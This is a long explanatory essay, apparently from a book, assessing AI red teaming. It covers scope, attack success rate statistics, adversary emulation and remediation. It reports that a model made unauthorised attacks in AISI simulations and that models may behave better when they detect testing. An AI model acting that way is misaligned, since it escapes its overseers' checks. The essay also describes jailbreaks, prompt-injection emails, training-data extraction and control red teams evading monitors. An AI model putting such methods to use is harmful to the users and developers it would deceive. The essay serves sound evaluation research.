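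The two kinds of risk are not as separate as they appear in the table. Feffer and Sinha count deceptive emails to steal passwords among the things that no AI should write in any situation, but the testers in the bank exercise write such emails with the bank's permission. Feffer and Sinha acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum.

The table is better evidence that adversarial testing varies widely than that everybody calls it red teaming. The researchers conclude that people have used many different approaches and "described them as red-teaming", but two of their four search phrases were for jailbreaks, so some of the papers may never have used the term.

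The comments responded to a request for information that NIST published in December 2023, after the White House order told it to write guidelines. Many companies and civil society groups complained that the order defined red teaming vaguely, and several supplied their own definitions. Google wrote that people often use the term as a catch-all for safety testing, which it called "confusing and potentially counter-productive". OpenAI, Mozilla and others asked NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of a whole system.

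The companies and the civil society groups disagreed about how much outsiders should take part in testing. Google wanted outside testing only where it was necessary and technically feasible, while civil society groups wanted it throughout a system's life. Since they wanted different rules, their agreement that the definition was too loose is some evidence that it was. Google and OpenAI asked for a tighter definition even though they could have benefited from a loose one.

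### What the critics claimed

Feffer and Sinha write that "gestures towards red-teaming" as a panacea for every possible risk "verge on security theater", and elsewhere they object to using red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns. This claim is narrower than people sometimes make it. They are criticizing the use of red teaming to end an argument, and they say only that this comes close to theater. They also limit the charge to red teaming as public documents describe it, and accept that companies may do effective work in private.

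The researchers also see considerable value in red teaming. In all six cases, the testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods, including standard question sets and software that scores text for toxicity, seemed to have missed. This counts in favour of red teaming, though the sample may overstate its success. The researchers could find only exercises that had been reported, and a company has more to report when its testers find something.

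The argument that red teaming is not a panacea is hard to dispute. Red teaming cannot address the electricity that AI consumes, or the danger that thousands of employers will reject the same applicant because they all use the same model. A test that catches abusive replies may also miss that a model will write fraudulent emails. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* likewise describes the practice as a small part of the tools that AI safety needs. It is harder to judge whether red-teaming exercises are as loosely defined as critics claim.

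### How many exercises state a scope

The testers in the bank exercise had a scope in the strict sense, a list of functions approved in advance. AI red teamers often want coverage instead. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), their main objective appears to be a complete view of the "harm surface", meaning all the ways a model or system could do harm. In computer security, coverage is mainly the job of a vulnerability assessment. An AI exercise that tries to cover everything has no boundary to state, and nobody can say when it is finished.

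The best evidence on what organisers tell their testers is the review of 228 exercises and methods by Feffer and colleagues, which is also the source of the thirteen dimensions along which instructions vary. Its appendix classifies 26 of the 38 exercises that used human testers by their target. The organisers named specific categories of harm in 21 of these and left the target open in only five.

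So the premise is too strong if it means that organisers usually give no direction. But organisers can name a category of harm without defining what falls within it. In one exercise from KAIST, a South Korean university, the organisers asked participants to draw out stereotypes about *jibangdae*, the country's regional universities, but did not define a harmful reply. For a competition involving AISI, by contrast, the organisers listed the categories of bad behaviour, defined them and set out rules of engagement. Both exercises count as specific in the appendix.

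Some automated methods also make the scope harder to determine, because nobody states the target harm in words. The attacking model learns it from examples or from a classifier's scores, as the red model did in the DeepMind study, so an outsider would have to inspect the data to find out what the exercise covered.

In the researchers' experiment with 45 versions of the instructions, the harm that an organiser named changed the odds of a successful attack nearly as much as the choice of target model. The harms were damage to people's autonomy, physical injury and psychological injury. For physical injury, the vaguest instructions named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most precise added a request for directions on making ricin, a poison. More precision helped the attacker with some harms and hindered it with others. On a well-guarded model, for example, naming a deadly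 act triggered refusals that vaguer requests avoided. Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a proprietary frontier model, once as the attacker and once as the target, and found the same main patterns.

The features that the researchers measured explain only a small part of why one attack succeeds and another fails. Still, organisers can change the result of an exercise without changing the model. A developer who reports few harmful replies may have a safe model, or may have asked its testers to test for harms that the model happens to handle well. The researchers conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

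A reader who has the testers' instructions can take the scope of the exercise into account. Feffer and colleagues found that some organisers publish the instructions in full, some withhold them to avoid helping attackers, and some publish a report that mentions red teaming without describing them. A secret scope is hardly better than none for someone deciding whether to trust the product. The researchers suggest that organisers who cannot safely publish the wording should at least describe it along the thirteen dimensions. That would show, for example, whether the testers had a definition of harm and how long they worked, without publishing a list of attacks.

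Spelda and Stritecky propose narrowing the models so that the scope of testing is easier to state. They cite a model LinkedIn adapted to match candidates with jobs. A general chatbot can discuss anything, so its testers must guess which topics matter, while testers of a hiring model can start from a short list of tasks and ask whom the model might treat unfairly in each. The hiring model is still hard to test, and this approach doesn't help test the general-purpose chatbots that prompted the charge of theater.

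### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers and researchers often summarize a red-teaming exercise as an attack success rate. These figures are well suited to giving assurance, because a falling rate looks like progress and a rival's higher rate looks like weakness. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, examine when such comparisons are meaningful and conclude that the evidence often does not support the claims people base on it.

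Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a medical example. Suppose 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for two years, and 40 per cent of patients on the old one survive for three. These figures don't show which treatment works better, because they measure different things, and a larger sample would not help. The paper argues that people routinely make the equivalent mistake when they compare attack success rates.

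To prevent it, they want organisers to state a threat model with three parts:

- **Success criteria.** These define exactly which replies count as undesirable for a given request. The definition is separate from the human or software judge that applies it, because the judge can make mistakes.
- **A goal distribution.** This describes the harmful requests of interest and how likely each one is. Testers then draw their sample of requests from it.
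- **Conditions.** These are the constraints, resources and information available to the attacker, such as the number of attempts and whether the attacker can practise on the target model.

A security team's threat model describes a likely attacker. This version also defines the probability that an attack succeeds, which the success rate is supposed to estimate. Two success rates are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and both estimates are accurate. Many studies fail the first condition because they count attempts differently.

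"Attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that work, but researchers usually report the share of *requests* for which the attacker eventually succeeds. If the attacker may try each request many times, the figure rises even though the model is unchanged.

Suppose an attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and each try is independent of the others. The probability that fifty tries all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so the probability of at least one success is about 92 per cent. One tester could therefore truthfully report a success rate of 5 per cent per try, and another a rate of 92 per cent within fifty tries, for the same attack on the same model.

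Huang and colleagues published a comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own method and 31 per cent for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method collected 392 replies to each harmful request and selected the one that looked most harmful, while the older method collected only one. Even a request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The new method may be better, but a comparison with such unequal numbers of tries cannot establish that.

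The Microsoft researchers also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its replies set to vary a great deal. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had scored 88 per cent on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the sophisticated methods had scored lower than plain repetition.

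The calculation with 50 tries assumed that every request has the same chance of success. But a 5 per cent average might mean either that each request succeeds once in twenty tries, or that one request in twenty always succeeds and the rest never do. In the first case, 50 tries per request raise the attacker's success rate from 5 to 92 per cent. In the second, the rate stays at 5 per cent, and the developer could concentrate on the few requests that always succeed.

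Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests under 49 settings that control how a model picks its words. The chance of success on a single try stayed at about 20 per cent for nearly all the settings, but the chance that at least one try in 49 succeeded rose as the replies became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost never succeeded a small chance on each try, so repeated tries could work. A developer who published only the single-try figure would have missed this increase.

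Success rates can mislead even when everyone counts attempts the same way. The 160 requests came from a list whose compilers had drawn on companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it breaks no reasonable policy, yet the answer counts as a successful attack. Of the list's ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were plainly harmless. The compilers had reported success rates above 80 per cent in that category as a sign that OpenAI's models violated the company's rules.

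Judges cause a subtler error when they make different kinds of mistakes on different models. Two models might each give in to exactly half of all attacks, and a software judge might classify 80 per cent of each model's replies correctly, yet the measured success rates could still differ. If the judge catches 76 per cent of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless ones, the measured rate is half of 76 plus half of 16, or 46 per cent. If it catches 90 per cent of the second model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60 per cent, and the second model looks much less safe although the two are equally safe. Researchers have seen this kind of error with Claude 2.1, which had a particular way of responding safely that judges often mistook for harm. This rarely happened with other models.

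These criticisms apply only in part to the instruction study. Feffer and colleagues tested every set of instructions with the same attacker, method and judge, so the results were comparable. But their single judge may have made more mistakes about some harms or models than others. They cite the Microsoft researchers' argument and treat their own success rates as a rough guide to where results differ.

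A success rate is weak evidence on the charge of theater unless the organiser also states the scope. A company that announces a fall from 10 to 2 per cent has told the public almost nothing if it leaves out which requests it used, how many tries the testers had and who judged the replies. Feffer and Sinha found that researchers also disagree about how much an attacker can do, with assumptions ranging from someone who can only type prompts to someone who can tamper with a model's training.

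### What testers prove by finding nothing

The result that people most often misread is a success rate of zero. A transcript of one harmful reply proves that a model can produce them, but testing cannot prove that it never will, because testers can try only some of the possible prompts. According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, so its results are a snapshot of what happened under particular conditions.

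Spelda and Stritecky explain the limit with an argument about ordinary software. A program with 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row can run in more than a billion different ways, and each extra decision doubles the number. Engineers cannot check them all, so they test a sample and infer the rest. That inference depends on an assumption about how errors are spread through the untested cases. The problem is worse for language models because they accept any text. If a model has a backdoor, testers who do not know the trigger may never find it.

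A clean test result can put an upper limit on how often ordinary users get harmful replies. Suppose testers draw 1,000 questions at random from those that real users ask, and no reply is harmful. If the true rate of harmful replies were 0.3 per cent, this would still happen about one time in 20, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. A chatbot that answers a million such questions a day might still give nearly 3,000 harmful replies.

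That limit does not apply to an attacker, who looks for the rare prompt that works and then uses it repeatedly, rather than choosing questions at random. Even if one group of testers fails a thousand times, a more skilled or patient group might succeed on its second day.

A red-teaming exercise that finds no failures still provides some evidence of safety, and a good scope makes that evidence stronger. If experienced testers spend three months trying to make an email assistant forward invoices and fail, its owner has good reason to think that the trick is difficult. But when crowdworkers spend 40 minutes each trying to make a chatbot "behave badly" and fail, that is little evidence about any particular harm, because they may never have attempted it. In Anthropic's study, nobody asked for malicious code, so the lack of successful attacks of that kind was no evidence that the models would refuse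 to write it.

Computer security tests also leave some functions untested, but a bank's supervisor at least receives a list of them. The public usually learns only that a chatbot's developer has red-teamed it.

### The case for open exploration

Defenders of loosely organised exercises can reply that a fixed scope excludes whatever its drafters did not think of. Early generative AI had no long record of past attacks to draw on, and its worst failures could easily lie outside any list. Chouldechova and colleagues accept the point and exempt exploratory red teaming from their criticisms. They regard it as a source of existence proofs that reveal "unknown unknowns", and see no need for a success rate when the aim is to find examples.

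In one such failure, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reproduce passages of its training data, including private information. The request mentions no dangerous subject, so an organiser who had told testers to keep to a list of harmful topics would have ruled it out.

Schneier criticises governments for defending against "movie-plot threats", overly specific scenarios such as terrorists with crop dusters. If officials guess the wrong plot, they have wasted the money. An AI exercise that spends its whole budget on one imagined misuse runs the same risk. Demanding a narrow scope may therefore replace one kind of security theater with another, in which testers show in detail that a model resists an attack nobody was planning.

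The reply is weak because open instructions do not by themselves produce open exploration. Testers under time pressure look for easy successes, and paying them for each completed task makes this worse. Feffer and Sinha studied six exercises and found none that gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous time and resources. The organisers who left their testers free also gave them too little time, so these cases don't show how well a crowd would explore if it had enough. The experts, who had months, examined risks in more detail, but they were few and the companies chose them.

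Another suggestion from CSET's workshop was to release a model to a limited group of users first, as software companies do with unfinished products. CSET describes this as more open-ended than red teaming and as a way for testers to see how people actually use the model. Because these users are not trying to break the model, they will find accidental failures more readily than ways to attack it.

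Organisers can combine a fixed scope with an open one. In some of the exercises that Feffer and Sinha studied, including OpenAI's work on GPT-4, organisers used the results of early rounds to help decide which risks to examine later. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) calls for specific threat models that testers follow closely, but leaves room for speculative ones, especially where researchers are looking for new kinds of attack. An open first round can find unusual failures, and a later round with a fixed scope can measure how often they occur and check whether a repair has worked.

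After an open search, a developer can publish what its testers found, but it cannot publish a meaningful rate or claim that the model is free of harms nobody looked for. After a test with a fixed scope, it can make a limited claim about the harms in that scope. In either case, Feffer and Sinha want the report to list the significant risks that the testers chose not to test.

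## Whether AI red teams emulate a real adversary

The second premise of the security theater charge is that AI red teams emulate no real attacker. The testers in the bank exercise imitated a gang that sends fraudulent payment orders, and chose their methods to match. Someone who spends an hour trying clever prompts on a chatbot may not be imitating any specific attacker. There is fairly good evidence that testing of this kind is common in published research, but much less evidence about companies' private work.

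### A comparison of 168 papers

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security to compare the two fields in a 2025 report, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* Several of the researchers then used the results in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which argues for merging the two kinds of team.

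The researchers recorded which stages of an exercise the papers mentioned. In pre-engagement, the red team and the organisation agree on the goals, the attacker to imitate and the rules. In scanning, the team looks for ways in, and in vulnerability analysis it works out which weaknesses are worth attacking. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none mentioned these stages or a break-in through conventional software. The security papers covered the stages better but described no attacks on AI components.

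The lack of pre-engagement matters most for the charge of theater, because pre-engagement is when somebody chooses which adversary to emulate. Automated testing makes this choice easy to skip, since a developer can set up the attacking model and its judge without deciding whom the attacker represents.

Most of the AI papers also appear to have dealt only with direct attacks through the prompt. Adversa AI, a security company, puts the number at 93 of 99 in *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* (2025), its summary of the institute's report. The company also puts the share for jailbreaks at 85 per cent without explaining the difference, so its figures are only a rough guide.

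A count of published papers shows little about private work. Researchers publish what is new, and someone who invents a jailbreak usually has no client to agree rules of engagement with. Professional red teams have clients, but their contracts often forbid them to publish. Security teams may therefore have attacked many AI components without publishing the results, and companies' AI teams may plan their exercises more carefully than academics do.

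The institute's findings are also not fully independent of the 2024 study that raised the charge of security theater, because Anusha Sinha and Michael Feffer worked on that study as well as on the comparison and the position paper. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, by a separate group, contains a similar criticism, that AI exercises concentrate on the model's behaviour and often lack the realistic scenarios of security engagements.

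### What researchers assume an attacker can do

Many AI papers imply an attacker, but Feffer and Sinha's survey found that the powers they assume differ widely. The DeepMind researchers assumed an attacker who could only send prompts. Others assumed one with enough computing power to search automatically for strings of characters that defeat a model's refusals. Some let the attacker compare two copies of a model, one with safety training and one without. Others assumed the attacker could tamper with the training data.

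Each assumption can be realistic for some products. Customers of a commercial chatbot can only send it prompts, while anyone with suitable hardware can study and retrain a model whose weights are public. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* adds that the developer of such a model cannot fix a weakness after release, because other people already have copies.

Red-teaming results can mislead when readers apply them to a different setting. An attack that requires a model's weights is not evidence that a customer can break into a hosted chatbot, unless researchers show that it also works without access to the weights. Similarly, a chatbot's safeguards may withstand a thousand customers typing prompts but offer no protection once its weights are public. Feffer and Sinha suggest that future guidelines ask researchers to state and justify their assumptions about the attacker. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*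 lists the threat model and the choice of software tools as the two key factors in designing an exercise.

### The easiest route

A realistic threat model also has to account for which available methods an attacker would bother to use. Academic work on attacking AI relies heavily on gradients. A gradient shows how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Someone with full access to the model can calculate the gradient, adjust the input in the direction that most helps the attack, and repeat until the model makes the desired mistake.

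In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (December 2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that criminals rarely go to the trouble of computing gradients. Any defence will fail against an attacker with enough resources, so defenders try to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Attackers look for the cheapest method that works, which often has nothing to do with the AI model.

The researchers examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose software detects fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the software was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. According to the slides that Apruzzese and colleagues presented in 2023, most of these pages were unlike anything in the software's training data. The researchers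 looked closely at a few of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

This evidence has gaps. The database can contain only incidents that somebody noticed and understood, and the 9,000 pages may exclude the best attacks, since the software would not have been uncertain about a page that fooled it completely. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)", and they accepted that powerful attackers might target AI models in future. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper about software that detects network intrusions, still reports no concrete evidence of such attacks, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this.

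Their review of academic work provides firmer evidence. Of 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour. Most instead counted the queries sent to the model.

A 2021 competition showed how misleading query counts can be. Contestants had to get fake web pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach. Both teams also relied on their knowledge of the subject, which a query count doesn't measure.

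Defenders face the same economics. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when it is worth hardening a model against manipulated inputs, which usually makes it less accurate. Suppose an ordinary model is right 95 per cent of the time, attackers supply 1 per cent of its inputs, and every attack succeeds. The model gets 5 per cent of the legitimate inputs wrong and all of the attackers' inputs, for a total error rate of 5.95 per cent. If every mistake is equally harmful, a hardened model is worth using only if its error rate is below 5.95 per cent. Hardening must therefore reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point, even before counting the extra expense of training.

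The result changes if successful attacks cost more than ordinary errors. A bank may recover a loan that its software approved by accident, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If each successful attack cost 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the hardened model could lose nearly 48 percentage points of accuracy and still break even by the same calculation. Whether to use a hardened model thus depends on how often attackers come and how much damage they do, and nobody can estimate either without considering who the attackers are. Raff and colleagues think that most companies do not need hardened models.

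A red team should therefore try simple attacks first, including those that avoid the model. But the cheapest attack can change. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap break-ins to AISI's test network suggest that an attack only a specialist could manage in 2022 may soon be within an ordinary criminal's budget. A team that copies past attackers therefore needs to keep checking which attacks new ones can afford.

### Whether a web search would do

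*From Firewalls to Frontiers* relays the criticism that jailbreak researchers ignore other ways to obtain the same content. A search engine may be the easiest way, and few attackers would jailbreak a chatbot to learn something an encyclopedia already explains.

Feffer and Sinha note that "how to build a bomb?" has become a default test question, although related information appears in Wikipedia and popular fiction. It is still a reasonable test. Developers have said that their models should refuse the question, so an answer shows that the refusals are brittle, whether or not the answer itself is alarming. The US Navy's Red Cell similarly used harmless dummy explosives to show that a real bomb could have got through.

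The comparison is limited because a developer may guard some subjects much more closely than others. Getting a dummy past the main gate does not show that an intruder could reach the armoury. Similarly, a jailbreak that produces familiar facts about explosives may fail on a question about pathogens, so testers still have to try the subject they are worried about.

The objection also applies only to information. A misused AI system might hold a persuasive conversation with a victim or forward somebody's invoices, which search results cannot do. A chatbot can also do more with information than retrieve it, for instance by combining scattered facts and correcting a user's mistakes. Testers can measure the difference by giving two groups the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, with one group using only the web and the other using both the web and the model. Any advantage the second group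 has is the model's contribution, which researchers often call uplift.

Tests for weapons misuse need this kind of comparison, and they need to be designed with a particular attacker in mind. A novice might gain a great deal from an explanation that a trained chemist would find elementary. An expert tester is a poor stand-in for a novice, because the expert knows which questions to ask and notices wrong answers. Experts are still needed to judge the replies, since in Microsoft's experience grading software is unreliable in specialised fields such as medicine and chemical weapons.

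Red teams that test AI models for weapons risks also have few real attackers to copy. A bank's test may include only one hypothetical scenario, but nearly all the scenarios in weapons testing would be hypothetical. Outsiders seldom learn which attacker the testers had in mind. Feffer and Sinha report that Anthropic kept its national security testers' findings private because it considered them too sensitive.

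### Microsoft's account of 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) is the fullest public account of a company's own practice. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The team starts from a plausible harm and works backwards to how someone could cause it. For each operation, it describes the system, the weakness, the impact, the methods and the "Actor", the person the testers imitate. It matches the methods to ATT&CK where possible, and to ATLAS, MITRE's similar catalogue of attacks on AI.

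Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five operations in detail:

| Product | Person imitated | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images | Hostile user | Put forbidden requests in a picture instead of in text |
| Language model | Scammer | Linked the model to speech software to see whether it could run a scam by voice |
| Chatbot | Person in distress | Held long conversations about grief or self-harm |
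| Image generator | Ordinary user | Asked for pictures of people at work without stating their sex |
| Video-processing application | Hostile user | Looked for conventional security flaws |

The video application had an outdated component, unrelated to AI, that could have let an attacker access internal resources with a crafted video file. The team found the flaw by scanning the services the application used, a stage missing from all 99 AI papers in the institute's review. In another operation, the testers combined several hand-written prompts to make a product extract private user data. They needed to understand the whole product, and they would have learned little about it from a jailbreak score for the underlying model.

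Microsoft's team shares the view that attackers use simple methods. It found that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. It also observed that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than the automatically generated strings that interest researchers.

The premise therefore doesn't hold for all AI red teams. But Microsoft's emulation is less detailed than a bank's. The attackers in the published cases are general types, such as a scammer, rather than known groups, and the account doesn't describe a separate stage for researching who is likely to attack a particular product. Microsoft also chose the five cases from more than 80 operations, so they may not represent the team's usual work.

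### Harm without an attacker

Two of the five Actors in Microsoft's cases meant no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a model to give harmful content to an innocent user than to someone who worked to extract it. They criticise most AI safety research for assuming hostile intent.

A tester who plays a person in distress is emulating someone who is not an adversary, which takes as much care as imitating a thief. Microsoft's testers worked with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms by severity. Using a jailbreak would spoil this kind of test, because it would show how the chatbot responds to attackers rather than to people seeking help.

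The people testing the image generator had even less need to play an adversary, because their test was closer to a survey than to an attack. They wrote prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss", sent each one 50 times, and recorded the apparent sex of the people in the pictures. The proportions were the evidence, since a single picture of a male boss and a female secretary would prove nothing.

### When the model is the threat

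The idea of an outside attacker also fits poorly when developers worry about what a model might do on its own. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* compares such a model to an insider threat, like an employee who already has access to the building. In September 2025 the paper judged that models pursuing aims their developers did not intend posed very little risk, or showed such behaviour only in artificial scenarios. A year later that judgement was outdated, as GPT-6 Astra was making unauthorised attacks in AISI's supply-chain simulations.

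In a test like AISI's, the testers give the model a task, an opportunity to break the rules and perhaps a reason to do so, and then watch what it does. Nobody plays the adversary, so the realism has to come from the situation. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual, just as bank staff would be more alert if they knew about the exercise.

People can also play the part of a hostile model. Researchers in AI control study how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. A red team tries to get harmful work past the monitoring and other safeguards, as the model might. This is adversary emulation in the old sense, although the players have to guess how the adversary would behave, as the Americans who played North Vietnam did in 1964.

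### Which tests need an emulated adversary

An exercise needs to emulate an adversary if it is meant to show how hard a product is to attack. Such attacks include hiding instructions in an assistant's email, stealing a model's weights, and trying to get weapons advice past a chatbot's safeguards. The organisers should state what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and what resources the attacker has, then let the testers take any route this attacker would take. Confining testers to the chat window makes sense only if the attacker would be confined to it too.

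To measure harm in ordinary use, testers need realistic users and enough conversations to estimate how often harm occurs. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability at all, they should try harder than any likely attacker would, so imitating one could weaken the test. To test the model's own conduct, they need a situation that the model treats as real. Researchers looking for new kinds of attack also don't need to emulate a known adversary, as long as they don't present their success rate as the chance that a real attacker would succeed.

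The premise therefore counts most against jailbreak studies that draw conclusions about attackers without describing one, and not against a team that checks how a chatbot answers a grieving user.

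## Whether findings lead to fixes or halted releases

Finding a serious flaw makes nobody safer if the organisation ignores the red team's report. European law requires a bank to plan a remedy for every finding, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves how to respond. For this reason, critics say that nobody is obliged to act on AI red teams' findings.

### What followed the six exercises

Feffer and Sinha traced what happened after the six exercises they studied, as far as public documents allowed. The testers found harmful or risky behaviour every time, but no developer responded by withholding its model. Instead, developers adopted ways of reducing the harm or merely proposed them. DeepMind's researchers, for example, suggested training a model specifically to make harmful replies less likely, but did not do so.

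In three of the six cases, the organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour. Anthropic released all of its crowdworkers' attacks so that others could test their own models with them, while OpenAI and DeepMind published only a selection. Anthropic also began piloting a process for telling affected parties about weaknesses its national security testers had found, but had not finished developing it when Feffer and Sinha wrote.

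The absence of a withheld release among the six publicised exercises is limited evidence that developers ignore findings. A developer who reduces a flaw and then releases the model has acted on the finding, and may have made the right decision. The contestants at DEF CON had no say in any company's release plans, and six exercises are a small sample.

More worryingly, outsiders often could not tell whether the remedies had worked. Developers of publicly available models often left out the details of their remedies, and the industry had no standard way to report improvements. Feffer and Sinha could not find out whether the flaws remained, and neither could customers.

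Feffer and Sinha explain why a red team might never stop a release. Employees who test their own company's model have conflicting interests and may never recommend halting its release. Outsiders are more likely to recommend it but usually lack the power to make it happen. Feffer and Sinha suggest mixed teams, as long as the company has to disclose what the team recommended and what it did in response. Their question bank covers who is in charge of each remedy, how anyone will test whether it works, and how the organisation will hold people to account.

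### Testers under pressure to lose

For *Organization Matters*, three researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming of generative AI. They found the first interviewees through professional and social networks, then asked them to suggest others. The interviewees worked for technology companies, contractors, universities and government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The researchers sorted the interviewees' answers under 266 labels and looked for common themes.

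Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before its public release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework and a delayed launch. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of testing, the boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

Another contractor's team attacked weather prediction software that used AI. The team made it produce reports of invented disasters, which managers at first thought might be useful for promotion on social media. The team also got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that fed it. The managers then ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," one tester said. The tester added that the flaw was in the system's basic design and that the defenders had no way to fix it.

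The testers were usually outnumbered and junior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant because regulators punish only the worst offenders.

Findings had more influence when someone outside the company could block the product. An intern who tested a virtual try-on application said that its early results did not meet Apple's App Store standards, which put the company under a lot of pressure.

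A manager on a different project told testers to skip any attack already described online, since the engineers would have fixed it. Testers who follow this instruction don't check whether those attacks still work.

The interviews show how pressure can suppress a finding, but not how often this happens. The interviewees all worked in one country, many knew one another, and junior testers may not learn what managers do with their reports. The researchers did not check the accounts against company records. They recommend involving red teams throughout development, when design changes are still inexpensive. In 2003, the Defense Science Board gave American commanders similar advice about timing.

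### Flaws that developers can reduce but not remove

Even a willing developer may be unable to remove a flaw. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues made ChatGPT leak training data by asking it to repeat a word forever. They told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI's patch blocked one way of extracting the data, but the model had still memorised it. The leak later appeared in Google's models too.

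If two companies use the same software, one repaired version works for both. Google and OpenAI train separate models by similar methods, so the same weakness can arise in both, and each company has to deal with it on its own.

A programmer can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and rewrite them. A language model's behaviour comes from a vast number of weights acting together, and engineers rarely know which to change, so they usually train the model further on examples of the attack paired with the reply they want. This makes the model more likely to refuse similar prompts, but nobody can list every rewording, translation or disguise an attacker might try. The extra training can also make the model refuse harmless requests, and later training for another purpose can weaken the refusals.

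Some flaws come from the same feature that makes a product useful. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, and those messages can contain hidden instructions.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from "behavioral flaws". Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that evaluates AI systems, counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if testers can reproduce it, it is widely agreed to be undesirable, malicious people could soon do real harm with it, and a specific and feasible technical fix exists. Transluce generally tells the developer about these vulnerabilities before the public. This head start makes most sense when the developer can use the time to fix something. Most of the problems Transluce finds in models' behaviour and safeguards are behavioral flaws. It treats only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, including universal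 jailbreaks, as security vulnerabilities.

A partial fix can still be worthwhile. Suppose a jailbreak works on 5 per cent of tries, each independent of the others, and further training cuts this to 0.5 per cent. An attacker who wants a 90 per cent chance of success now needs about 460 tries instead of 45. Someone with unlimited patience will get through either way. But if the developer also suspends any account after 20 suspicious requests, the chance of success before suspension falls from about 64 per cent to about 10 per cent. The attacker can open more accounts, but this takes time and gives the developer more chances to notice.

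The developer can respond to such a finding by retraining the model, filtering its replies, watching for misuse or removing one of the product's permissions. Removing a permission is often the most reliable. If the email assistant cannot forward a message until the user confirms it, a hidden instruction can no longer make it send out invoices unnoticed, even if the model still follows the instruction. The developer then has to repeat the original attack, try variations and check that the product still handles harmless requests. It also has to run these tests on every later model and state the remaining risk, as a bank does in its remediation plan.

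OpenAI reported doing some of this for GPT-6 Astra. It ran regression tests, which checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and used its latest automated attackers to check the improvements. Testing against old jailbreaks is the opposite of telling testers to skip known attacks. Feffer and Sinha had trouble finding this kind of follow-up in public accounts, although OpenAI was checking its own work.

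### Paid flaw reports at DEF CON

A developer that cannot change a model people have already downloaded can still change what it tells them about the model. The second DEF CON event, in August 2024, took this approach with OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute that publishes its models' weights. The organisers reported that 495 people took part.

Participants reported flaws in OLMo. A panel that included people responsible for the model's safety judged whether each report showed a need to change the public documentation of the model's purpose, capabilities and hazards. The panel paid cash for reports that did.

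At the 2023 contest, the companies did not have to respond on the day. In 2024, someone responsible for the model read each report and decided what to do about it. Correcting a model's documentation does not stop the model from producing a harmful reply, and it helps only the people who read it, but it can warn a hospital, for example, not to use the model for a purpose the developer never intended. The 2024 event shows that a developer can follow up on reports at a public contest, but the organisers needed only one developer to cooperate, and that developer was a non-profit with no commercial launch to protect.

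### The model that OpenAI shelved

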